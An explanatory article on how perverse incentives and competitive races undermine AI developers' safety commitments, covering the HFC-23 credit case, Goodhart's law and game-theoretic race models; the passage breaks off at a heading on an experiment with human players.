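# Perverse incentives in competitive technology development and how they undermine safety commitments

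## What a perverse incentive is, and when keeping a promise pays

A perverse incentive is a reward or penalty that encourages the opposite of what its designers wanted. The term comes from economics, where the usual examples involve a government that pays people to reduce a problem and ends up with more of it. The term also covers a market that undermines a promise, even if nobody designed it to do so. Two companies may both want a technology to be safe and promise to take precautions, but customers may still go to whichever company drops the precautions first. The market then rewards the opposite of what both companies wanted.

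Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time, have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities and to hold back models they cannot make safe. Governments have put similar duties into contracts, statutes and treaties. A safety commitment is any such promise or duty to limit the risk of a technology, even if doing so slows development or reduces sales. A breach is an act against a commitment while it is in force. A developer that first rewrites a commitment and then does what the old text forbade has weakened the commitment but not breached it, because the old text is no longer in force. Whether a commitment survives competition depends on what a party gains from a breach, how likely others are to find it, what the party then loses, and what it loses by keeping its promise when rivals break theirs.

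Perverse incentives are easy to confuse with externalities and moral hazard. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, such as smoke from a factory drifting over the next village. It can arise even when nobody set out to influence anyone's behaviour. Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear the loss, as when a driver with full insurance stops locking the car.

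### The cobra bounty

The best-known story about a perverse incentive is probably untrue. In the usual version, the British authorities in Delhi offered a reward for dead cobras, and residents bred cobras to collect it. When officials cancelled the scheme, the breeders released their snakes, which left the city with more cobras than before. The German economist Horst Siebert took the phrase "cobra effect" from this story for a 2001 book.

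Le Breton (2024), in *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze*, points out that there is little evidence that people bred snakes for the reward. *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, by the Indian snake-rescue organisation Friends of Snakes Society, traces the claim to an 1873 newspaper item about Madras, where the government had paid £15,728 in a year for more than 1.25 million snakes and then cut the reward. The newspaper mentioned an allegation of breeding but doubted it, since the countryside held more wild snakes than anyone could catch. By 1877 the government of Bombay was arguing that a higher reward would only encourage breeding, though it cited no case. Ten years later it consulted the Bombay Natural History Society, whose secretary thought breeding in captivity "highly improbable". Villagers did collect wild eggs and keep them until they hatched, to see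 whether the young were venomous and would earn the reward.

The Friends of Snakes Society found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution, though missing records cannot prove that nobody ever bred a cobra for money. The only effect the documents show is that officials cited fear of a perverse incentive, with no case to support it, as an argument against raising the reward.

### Paying factories to destroy HFC-23

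A much better documented case comes from climate policy. HFC-23 is a waste gas that forms when factories make HCFC-22, a common refrigerant. Under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), part of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, projects in developing countries earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, that they cut from emissions. Companies in rich countries could buy the credits and count them towards their own emission limits. The scheme treated a tonne of HFC-23 as equal to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so burning a tonne earned a factory 11,700 credits.

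*Massive climate subsidies for HFCs industry to continue*, a statement by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, puts the cost of burning HFC-23 at about €0.17 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, against credits that had fetched €10 to €12. For a whole tonne of HFC-23, that makes about €2,000 in costs and at least €117,000 in revenue. A typical plant produced some 3 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of refrigerant, so each tonne of refrigerant brought about 351 credits, worth at least €3,500. That was more than twice as much as the refrigerant itself, which sold for around €1,600 a tonne.

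Other estimates of the margin are close to this one. EUbusiness' *Emissions Trading* (2010), which reproduces a European Commission briefing, gives credit revenues of up to 78 times the investment and running costs. According to Carbon Market Watch's *Double standards on offsets in EU legislation* (2013), Europe spent €1.8 billion on HFC-23 credits between 2008 and 2010 for destruction that cost €25.6 million, a ratio of about 70. All three bodies wanted to end or restrict the credits, so they had no reason to understate the margin. Still, even a tenth of that margin would have more than covered the value of the refrigerant a plant loses by running inefficiently. HFC-23 also supplied almost 30 per cent of all credits when *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?* (Wara, 2007) criticised the scheme.

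The designers had seen the danger and written two caps into the rules. The CDM Meth Panel's *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"* describes both. The first limited the refrigerant output on which a plant could earn credits to its highest annual output between 2000 and 2004. The second limited the waste rate it could claim, in tonnes of HFC-23 per tonne of refrigerant, to 3 per cent or the plant's own lowest annual rate from those years, whichever was lower. Newer plants could not join.

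Plants then adjusted their operations to the caps. Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) reviewed 163 monitoring reports and found that eleven of the seventeen plants with credits ran at or just above the maximum waste rate for which they could claim credits, although rates had varied far more before. One plant made 15 to 20 tonnes of refrigerant a day until it reached its yearly cap, shut down in April 2008, and restarted on 1 May, the first day of its next crediting year. The UN panel counted twelve plants that stopped production when they reached the cap.

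The most telling evidence comes from two plants that had used up a year's allowance of credits and could earn nothing more for a while, whatever their waste rate. Both had much lower waste rates in those months. One of them, in China, averaged 1.1 per cent over five months at a normal level of output, then went back above its cut-off when credits were available again. This is about as close to an experiment as the case offers, because the equipment stayed the same while the payments stopped. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011), a peer-reviewed paper, reports the finding. However, it covers only two plants, and the UN panel noted that the waste rate also depends on how hard a plant is running and on the age of its catalyst.

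The evidence from Russia is stronger. A sister scheme there, Joint Implementation, also paid for destroying HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride, another potent greenhouse gas. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports on a 2015 study of the plants by Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss. At a plant in Perm, waste sulphur hexafluoride rose from 2 per cent of useful output to 16.9 per cent once the waste could earn credits. Schneider estimated that Russian plants received 28 to 33 million excess credits. Only 3 per cent of the credits under Joint Implementation came from projects that the international supervisory committee had overseen, so a plant that inflated its waste was unlikely to be challenged.

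Governments could have ordered the plants to burn the gas at trivial cost, but such an order threatened the credits. China, the source of 80 per cent of the CDM's HFC-23 credits, took 65 per cent of the revenue in tax, so it had a financial reason not to issue one. The buyers' side acted instead. In June 2011 the European Commission adopted a ban on using these credits from May 2013 (IISD 2011). The ban ended the reward for burning the gas as well as the reward for producing it. HFC-23 emissions were still higher than expected years later, and EIA attributes up to half of the worldwide excess between 2015 and 2022 to China.

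### Rewards, measures and targets

The management scholar Steven Kerr described the general pattern in his 1975 paper *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. In one of his examples, universities hope that professors will teach well but reward them for publishing. Kerr put much of the blame on a preference for what managers can see and count. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can be a sensible way to do so. The objection has some force, because an AI company that pays bonuses for fast releases while professing to care about safety may sincerely want both, so the mismatch alone does not prove hypocrisy. But an outsider can still infer from the bonuses which goal is likely to give way when the two conflict.

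Goodhart's law concerns the measure on which a reward depends. In the early 1970s central banks began to use the quantity of money to guide policy, and each picked the measure of it that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, often worst for the measure the bank had picked. The British economist Charles Goodhart concluded that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. In his own account, reproduced in Central Bank Online's *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its best-known form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

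The 3 per cent cap on HFC-23 is a good example of Goodhart's law. It was a fair average of how plants ran before anyone paid for the waste, but a bad guide to how they would have run afterwards without the payment. Goodhart also made the less famous point that authorities who have set a target want to report success, and may ignore manipulation when they notice it. The inspectors and the people they inspect can then both prefer a favourable figure to an accurate one.

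### Two rival developers

Under competition, each party's best choice may depend on what a rival does, which was not the case for the refrigerant plants. Suppose two AI developers have each promised to spend several months testing every new model before release. Each can keep the promise or break it. A payoff is everything an actor gains or loses from a choice, given what the others choose. The payoffs in the table below are invented, and the first number in each cell is developer A's.

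| | B keeps the commitment | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the commitment** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaks it** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps its promise, A gets 3 for keeping and 5 for breaking. If B breaks its promise, A gets 0 for keeping and 1 for breaking. A does better by breaking its promise whatever B does, so it doesn't need to know B's intentions. The same reasoning holds for B. Both therefore break their promises and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept them. This outcome is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no actor can gain by changing only its own. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma, and any payoffs in the same order (5 above 3 above 1 above 0) produce it.

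The gain from breach is how much better off an actor is for breaking a commitment than for keeping it, before any penalty. In the table, it is 2 when the rival keeps its commitment and 1 when the rival breaks it. A developer that keeps its commitment alone forgoes that gain of 1, but it loses more from the rival's breach, which cuts its payoff from 3 to 0. These incentives exist even if neither developer is greedy or indifferent to safety. The table leaves out a good deal, including harm to the public, and models with many firms and degrees of safety produce less uniform results.

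### How large a penalty has to be

Now add a regulator, or a contract with teeth. The expected penalty is the chance that someone catches and punishes the breach, *p*, multiplied by the size of the punishment, *F*. It comes off the breaker's payoff, so breaking is worth 5 − *pF* against a rival who keeps and 1 − *pF* against a rival who breaks. Keeping is best in the first case if 3 > 5 − *pF*, which means an expected penalty above 2. In the second case 0 > 1 − *pF*, and anything above 1 will do. An expected penalty above 2 therefore makes keeping the best choice whatever the rival does:

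*p* × *F* > 2, or *p* > 2 / *F*

With a penalty of 10, the chance of detection has to exceed 20 per cent for the developer to do better by keeping its promise. Real AI laws cap their fines. If the cap is 4, the chance has to exceed 50 per cent. If the cap is 2, the developer is indifferent between keeping and breaking the promise even when detection is certain.

If the expected penalty is between 1 and 2, each developer wants to be the only one that breaks its promise. With a penalty of 1.5, for example, a developer that breaks alone gets 3.5, which is better than the 3 it would get if both kept their promises. If its rival also breaks, it gets −0.5, which is worse than the 0 it would get by keeping. The stable outcome is one breaker and one keeper, so a penalty in this range may reward whichever developer moves first and leave the more scrupulous one with nothing.

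The required penalty also grows with the prize. If the only party to break the promise wins 9 instead of 5, the gain from breach is 6. A penalty of 10 then deters breach only if the detection rate is above 60 per cent, and a penalty of 4 cannot deter it even if detection is certain. A fixed fine that deters when a law passes can therefore become a minor expense a few years later as the prize grows.

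### When the same rivals meet again

Developers release models year after year, and the victim of a breach can answer it in the next round. Suppose each follows a blunt rule: keep the commitment as long as the other has kept it, and after a single breach never cooperate again. Let *d* be what a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth today. A developer that always keeps gets 3 in every round, which adds up to 3 / (1 − *d*). One that breaks gets 5 now and 1 in each round afterwards, or 5 + *d* / (1 − *d*). Keeping is at least as good when

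3 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d* / (1 − *d*)

Multiplying through by 1 − *d* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, so *d* must be at least one half. A developer that breaks its promise gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round. The losses at least equal the gain if the developer values the next round at least half as much as the present one.

Discounting alone would rarely bring *d* below this threshold, since few companies discount next year's profits by 50 per cent. But *d* also has to include the chance that there is a next round on the same terms. Suppose a developer discounts next year's payoff by only 10 per cent but sees an even chance that the present generation of models will settle the race for good. Its *d* is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, so the promise no longer holds, even if the developer is wrong about how soon the race will end.

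The threshold also assumes that the rival notices every breach. In practice, a company that falls behind cannot always tell whether its competitor skipped the tests or just built a better model. If the rival detects a breach with probability *q*, keeping the promise is stable when *q* × *d* / (1 − *d*) is at least 1. At *d* = 0.8, the rival has to catch at least a quarter of breaches, and at *d* = 0.5 it has to catch them all. Verification, which lets outsiders check whether a company is keeping its commitment, therefore matters even without a regulator to impose fines.

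Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If two developers each expect the other to break its promise, both will keep breaking their own, however much they value the future. A breaker may also count on being forgiven, because carrying out the threat of retaliation leaves the victim with 1 a round, while reconciling would bring 3.

Keeping a commitment is worthwhile when the expected penalty for breaking it, plus any future benefits lost as a result, exceeds the gain from breaking it. This requirement is called the compliance condition.

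### Three forms that recur

Perverse incentives take three main forms when competitors have made safety commitments. In a rewarded breach, a developer does better by breaking its promise than by keeping it, as with the 5 in the table. A large enough expected penalty removes this advantage.

In punished compliance, a developer loses money, customers or position because it kept its promise, as with the 0 in the table. Heavier penalties for breaking the promise may make the developer keep it, but they don't reduce its losses, and they give it a strong reason to weaken the commitment or avoid making another. A rule that also binds the rival would help, as would compensation for the developer that keeps its promise.

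An empty measure is a test, threshold or report that a developer can satisfy without providing the safety it is meant to show. The HFC-23 plants, for example, could stay within both caps while producing waste just to burn it. The compliance condition gives no protection in such cases because an inspector has no breach to detect, and a harsher penalty only makes the developer more careful to satisfy the measure.

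## Mathematical models of a race to build a risky technology

The two developers in the table could only keep a promise or break it. Real developers choose how much safety to aim for, and what they give up for it depends on how close their rivals are. Several researchers have built models with both features. Most of these models leave out promises and calculate how much safety competitors would choose if nothing bound them. A safety commitment has to withstand the incentive to drop to that level.

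### A leader's safety depends on its lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so each unit of safety slows a team by one unit. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in a disaster for everyone.

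A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's project succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's win. When *e* is 0, the team does not care who builds the AI, and when *e* is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all capabilities are public and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The leader wants as much safety as it can have and still win. If it chooses *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by going below *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth at most *s* − Δ. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the runner-up then gets 1 − *e*. The runner-up stays behind as long as

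*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ / *e*

The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ / *e*, or to 1 if its lead is larger than the enmity. Any higher level would give the runner-up an incentive to overtake. Armstrong and colleagues give this formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60 per cent. The runner-up then chooses a safety level of 0.2. Its expected payoff would be 0.2 from winning and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from losing, so it has no reason to cut safety further. Two teams that are exactly level take no precautions at all, even if their enmity is slight.

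These figures are the best case. The same payoffs allow worse equilibria, in which the runner-up takes a risk it would regret if it won, and the leader has to take more risk to stay ahead. At enmity 0.5, for example, the runner-up might choose a safety level of 0.1 and force the leader down to 0.3.

The model also shows how much each team would gain by breaking a mutual promise of complete safety. The leader wins anyway, so it has no reason to break the promise unless it expects the runner-up to do so. The runner-up gets 1 − *e* by keeping its promise and almost 1 − Δ by cutting its safety just enough to overtake, so it gains almost *e* − Δ from the breach. With a lead of 0.2, this is about 0.8 at enmity 1 and 0.3 at enmity 0.5. Because the gain is largest for a close second, an inspector who monitored only the market leader would miss the company with the stronger incentive to breach.

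### More information and more teams

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when teams know less. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Skill mostly decides the race when *μ* is high, but a team can gain a lot by skipping precautions when it is low.

Suppose none of *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε / *μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing to an equally safe rival. The extra risk only matters if the team wins, which happens with probability 1 / *n*, so the expected loss from the cut is ε / *n*. Setting the expected gain equal to this loss gives *s* = *μ* / (*en*), again up to a maximum of 1. With five teams instead of two, the expected loss drops from ε / 2 to ε / 5 while the gain stays the same, so every team cuts safety more.

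The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster when enmity is 1 and *μ* is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams don't know where they stand. This is because a team without that information has to choose one level of safety for every situation it might be in, but if it can see a rival close behind, it knows that a small cut in safety may decide the race.

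Either of the other two cases can be the riskier one. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and *μ* of 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent if all capabilities are public and 78 per cent if each team knows only its own. Adding teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. At enmity of 0.5 and *μ* of 6, the risk is about 2 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks in that situation and a weak team seldom beats four others.

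The teams in this model choose once and can't respond to what they learn, so the result doesn't show that AI companies should keep their progress secret. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is not an equilibrium but mutual restraint is, with the leader pausing until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can occur.

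Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. If a firm can hide new capabilities until it releases them, it can build a longer lead before its rival responds, so it gains more by cheating. This model seems more realistic for companies that release new systems every few months and watch each other closely. The warning from Armstrong and colleagues applies better to the end of a race, when there may be no time left to respond.

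### Racing for a prize with negative expected value

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, and safety lowers the risk of "doom", an existential catastrophe. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. The ε / *n* in the older model suggests that this happens because a firm's own precautions only matter if that firm wins, and each firm is less likely to win when there are more of them.

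The model also has a critical market size below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. In larger markets, the expected value is negative, but firms race anyway.

Some invented numbers help explain why a firm would join such a race. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, doom would be a loss of 300 for every firm, and there is a 30 per cent chance that AGI brings doom. The winner can expect 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300, or −20, so a firm with no rivals would not build it. But if a rival is already racing, a firm that stays out still faces the 30 per cent chance of doom and expects −90. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, it expects 0.5 × 70 − 90, or −55, which is still a loss but a smaller one than if it stays out.

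With these numbers, it is also an equilibrium for neither firm to race, in which case both get 0. Each firm races only because the other does. Dziuda gives much the same explanation in an account of the research by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work. The argument assumes that one more competitor adds little to the danger. In the example, the firm would do better to stay out if its entry raised the chance of doom above 40 per cent.

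*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result and calls these conditions the "suicide region". This result contradicts the logic of nuclear deterrence, in which a large enough shared catastrophe makes everyone hold back. Fudenberg and Koh's model is consistent with deterrence, since high risk rules out racing. The difference seems to depend on whether a firm can lower the risk by stopping. In the example, a firm that stays out doesn't change the risk because its rival carries on, whereas the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model can keep the most advanced system from getting more dangerous by pausing. So a company that trails the field may be right that its own restraint would achieve little, but the leading company can't make that argument so easily.

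The finding about the number of firms depends partly on the fixed pool of resources. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead gives each additional lab its own computing power. The labs split this between capability research, safety research and customers, and the share for safety stays at 5 per cent. In the main version, where the number of labs does not affect total risk at a given speed, two labs put 11 per cent of their computing power into capability research, three put in 50 per cent, and four put in the maximum of 95 per cent. If each new lab adds a separate danger, the share for capability research can fall as labs join, but total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

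In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Above the critical market size, it also makes doom more likely once AGI arrives, but below that size it makes doom less likely, because firms have enough to spend on safety as well as speed. Capping computing power in a market with few firms would therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. But a regulator would have to know whether the industry is above or below the critical size, which presumably depends on guesses about how likely doom is and how bad it would be for the firms.

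### Whether rivals slow down too

The race models are less bleak than the two-developer table because one firm's restraint can change its rivals' incentives. According to UChicago Harris, if a firm credibly promises slower, safer development, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. The promise has to be credible because the firm that made it would often gain by speeding up again.

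Gan finds that rivals may also speed up. When one lab holds back, the odds of winning improve for all the others. They now have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But if each of them still has less than an even chance of winning, a little extra speed also buys more additional chance than it did before. For small acts of restraint by one of *n* equally matched labs, rivals slow down only if

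prize / value of the lab without the prize > *n*(*n* − 2)

The right-hand side is 0 for two labs, so a lone rival always slows down. It is 3 for three labs and 15 for five, so four competitors would follow a lab's example only if the prize were worth more than fifteen times the rest of the lab's business. This result comes from one model, and larger acts of restraint can still slow rivals when small ones don't. Even so, it is a reason to doubt that a company can lead a crowded industry to safety by example.

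A rule that binds every company relieves the pressure to cut safety without letting a rival get ahead. Bueno de Mesquita concludes from this that companies asking for industry-wide regulation may just want that relief and need not be acting out of public spirit.

### Releasing early or waiting for a rival's mistakes

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when two firms release AI systems that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its system in the first period, or spend that period testing it and decide in the second whether to release it. Releasing a system reveals whether it is safe, and the firm can withdraw an unsafe one before it does further harm. If a firm releases first and its system proves safe, it keeps more than half the market when its rival enters.

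Suppose a safe system earns a firm 1 per period if it has the market to itself, an unsafe one costs it 1 in liability, and there is a 55 per cent chance that a system is unsafe. Releasing it in the first period then yields an average profit of 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10. Suppose also that tests catch every unsafe system, so that a firm learns nothing from an early release that testing would not reveal. If the two firms wanted to maximise their joint profit, both would wait.

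But the firm that releases first wins a larger share of the later market if both systems turn out to be safe. If the technologies are similar, the chance that both are safe might be 40 per cent. A first mover that keeps 80 per cent of the market has 30 points more than an equal split, so its expected gain is 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12. This is more than the 0.10 it loses by releasing early, so each firm releases early whatever the other does. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

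If the first mover keeps only 70 per cent, the gain is 0.08 and releasing alone is not worthwhile. If the rival releases early, however, the two firms split both the market and the loss, so joining brings a loss of only 0.05. Either both wait or both release, though both would be better off waiting. The paper attributes the early releases in this case to a fear of missing out. If the first mover keeps 60 per cent, the gain falls to 0.04 and both firms wait.

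That middle case assumes that an unsafe system with half the customers costs the firm half as much. This is reasonable for faults that harm one user at a time, but much less so for a catastrophe that a single copy of the system could cause. If each firm had to pay the full cost, joining a rival's early release would cost 0.325 instead of 0.05, and fear of missing out would no longer be enough to make a firm join.

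Similar technologies make early release more attractive because if one firm's system is safe, its rival's is more likely to be safe too. If the two systems' risks were unrelated, the chance that both were safe would be about 20 per cent, and the gain from going first would be half as large as with similar technologies. Many AI products build on a handful of underlying models, so the case of similar technologies may be closer to reality.

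Firms can also lose by waiting too long. Suppose the two systems are so alike that both are safe or both are unsafe, with a 60 per cent chance that they are unsafe. Tests catch 80 per cent of unsafe systems, and the first mover keeps 60 per cent of the market. A firm that releases alone has an expected payoff of 0.04, while the firm that watches it has one of 0.16. If both wait and rely on their own tests, each expects about 0.09. Neither firm wants to go first, although together they would earn 0.20 if one of them did and only 0.18 if neither did.

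Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but it is insufficient only from the firms' point of view. They find that society does best if both firms wait, provided that a catastrophe would harm society far more than it would harm the firms and that the two periods count about equally. In that case, the public is safer because each firm holds back in the hope of learning from the other's accident.

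A firm that stays out of the market in this model loses nothing when its rival's system fails, and may even gain the rival's customers, whereas a firm that stays out of the AGI race still suffers along with everyone else if a rival's system causes a catastrophe. Competition can therefore encourage caution about harms that fall only on the company that caused them, such as a product recall, but haste about harms that would ruin everybody.

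Liability alone does not end the race to the bottom in this model. Even if the law sets liability so that the firms' joint interest matches the public's, each firm still wants the larger share that comes from moving first. The paper proposes encouraging more varied technology and reducing the first-mover advantage, for instance by supporting open models. Where governments can't do much about either, it finds a case for regulating releases directly.

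### How large the prize for being first has to be

In all these models the leading firm has an advantage, though it is much larger in some than in others. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only one team can build the AI. In Gan's main scenario, a lab that is a year ahead of two equally matched rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning the commercial prize, compared with one third if all three are level. This modest advantage is enough to make three labs race through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served the labs' joint interest would lengthen that stage to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 per cent.

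These are scenario figures, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research. The exercise is more useful for comparing the causes of the risk. The risk would fall from 75 to 12 per cent if speed no longer affected who won the prize, and to 33 per cent if each lab bore the full danger of its own research but still competed for the prize.

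The prize appears to be the stronger force, partly because Gan chose how much it depends on speed so that the labs would race as fast as the scenario assumed. The result also depends on the scenario's starting risk. Removing the reward for speed closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and a common rule when that risk is 75 per cent, but only 69 per cent of the gap when it is 25 per cent.

Whether real AI companies gain a lasting advantage from being first is an open question. Choi and colleagues suggest they could, because user data helps improve the next model and customers find it harder to switch once an assistant has learned their habits. A lab with better models can also use them to speed up its own research. But Choi and colleagues also cite Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, who argue that the advantage from data may be weaker when rivals can get the same data or when learning soon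 levels off. Companies have less reason to rush if early leads fade quickly.

The models also simplify the trade-off between speed and safety. Some safety work improves the product, since a coding assistant that never deletes the wrong files is safer and easier to sell. Companies would do that work even if they hadn't promised to. The models describe precautions that don't improve the product, such as holding back a finished system for more tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a company that delays a release for this reason risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

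Better safety research does not remove the trade-off either, because companies may give up part of the added safety to move faster. In Gan's model, if safety research yielded a quarter more knowledge and companies kept their old pace, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 per cent.

### Customers who pay for safety

The most important omission from these models is the customer. In many markets buyers reward safety, and manufacturers compete to provide it. Parents pay more for a safer car seat, and car makers advertise their crash-test results. A business that uses AI to handle its customers' money has good reason to avoid a supplier with a record of accidents. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that insurers, auditors, procurement departments and investors who run background checks can all reward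 responsible developers. If this is right, competition could lead developers to make their AI safer.

Customers are easy to add to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Let *w* be the share of the competitive cost of safety that paying customers make good. A unit of safety then lowers a team's score by 1 − *w* instead of 1, and the same reasoning as before gives the leader a safety level of

Δ / (*e*(1 − *w*)), up to 1

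With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, safety is 0.2 without such customers. If they cover half the cost, safety doubles to 0.4. If they cover 80 per cent, it reaches 1 and the risk of disaster disappears. Customers don't have to cover the whole cost, because the leader can give up some of its lead to make up the rest. Two level teams have no lead to give up, so they still take no precautions unless customers cover everything.

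This works only if customers can tell a safe system from an unsafe one. A buyer can see that a chatbot gives wrong answers but not that it might help somebody make a weapon. If buyers rely on a certificate or a test score instead, they may pay extra for something that doesn't measure safety. Buyers also differ in what they will pay for. By one often-repeated figure, only 2 per cent of Ford's customers bought seat belts when the company sold them as a $27 option.

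The race also depends on what customers accept as proof of safety. In the model by Choi and colleagues, the first mover's larger market share can also represent a premium that buyers pay for a system with a proven record. The quickest way to get such a record is to release the system. A larger premium therefore makes early release more attractive, so customers who care about safety could worsen the race to the bottom. If they instead paid the premium for systems tested thoroughly before release, a firm that waited would earn some of it and have less reason to hurry.

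Even well-informed customers pay mainly for their own safety. A business customer may pay extra for a system that will not leak its data, but it has little reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly hurt other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies also have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Customers may therefore demand more protection against ordinary faults than against catastrophes.

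Gan's scenario gives a rough idea of how much risk would remain if customers stopped rewarding speed altogether, a bigger change than most advocates of market incentives would claim. Each of the three labs would still take into account only a third of the danger it created, and the risk of catastrophe would be 12 per cent, twice as high as under a common rule.

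## Experiments in which people and language models race

The firms in the race models work out their best choice and expect their rivals to do the same. Real people may be more cautious than these firms, or may cut corners only because a rival did. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid pairs of people to race each other and recorded every choice.

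### The rules of the race

Of the 471 people recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers pay volunteers to take part in studies, 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time, and 27 failed a test on the rules. Those who finished earned £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended partly on their choices. Each player represented a company racing one anonymous rival for "technological supremacy".

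In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. A Safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an Unsafe move by 1.5. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. Each round paid much less: 1 point each if both played Safe, 2 each if both played Unsafe, and otherwise 2.4 for the Unsafe player and 0.6 for the Safe one.

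Unsafe moves could lead to a setback that wiped out everything a player had earned in the race, but only if the player won or tied. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of a setback.

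In a nine-round race, a player who always chooses Safe takes 9 steps and one who always chooses Unsafe takes 13.5. The Unsafe player wins 100 points and earns another 9 × 2.4 = 21.6 along the way. If the maximum risk is 60 per cent, there is a 40 per cent chance of keeping the total, so it is worth 0.4 × 121.6 = 48.6 on average. The Safe player keeps 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. The same arithmetic gives these average earnings:

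| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | 61.2 each | 109.4 and 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 each | 27.2 each | 48.6 and 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 each | 6.8 each | 12.2 and 5.4 |

At 10 per cent, playing Unsafe earns more whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. At 60 and 90 per cent, a player who has to pick one move for the whole race does best by matching the rival, so neither two Safe players nor two Unsafe players have a reason to switch.

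Players could also mix their moves, which makes complete safety much harder to sustain. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move wins the race by 9.5 steps to 9. Even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent, one Unsafe move in nine carries a risk of only 10 per cent, so the player can expect 0.9 × 110.4 = 99.4 points instead of 59. A rival who copies the other player's last move removes most of this advantage. If a player moves Unsafe in the first round, the rival draws level in the second, and the first player can expect 54 points, less than the 59 from staying Safe. But from the fifth round on, there is a 20 per cent chance that the race ends before the rival can respond to an Unsafe move.

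### How people responded to their rivals

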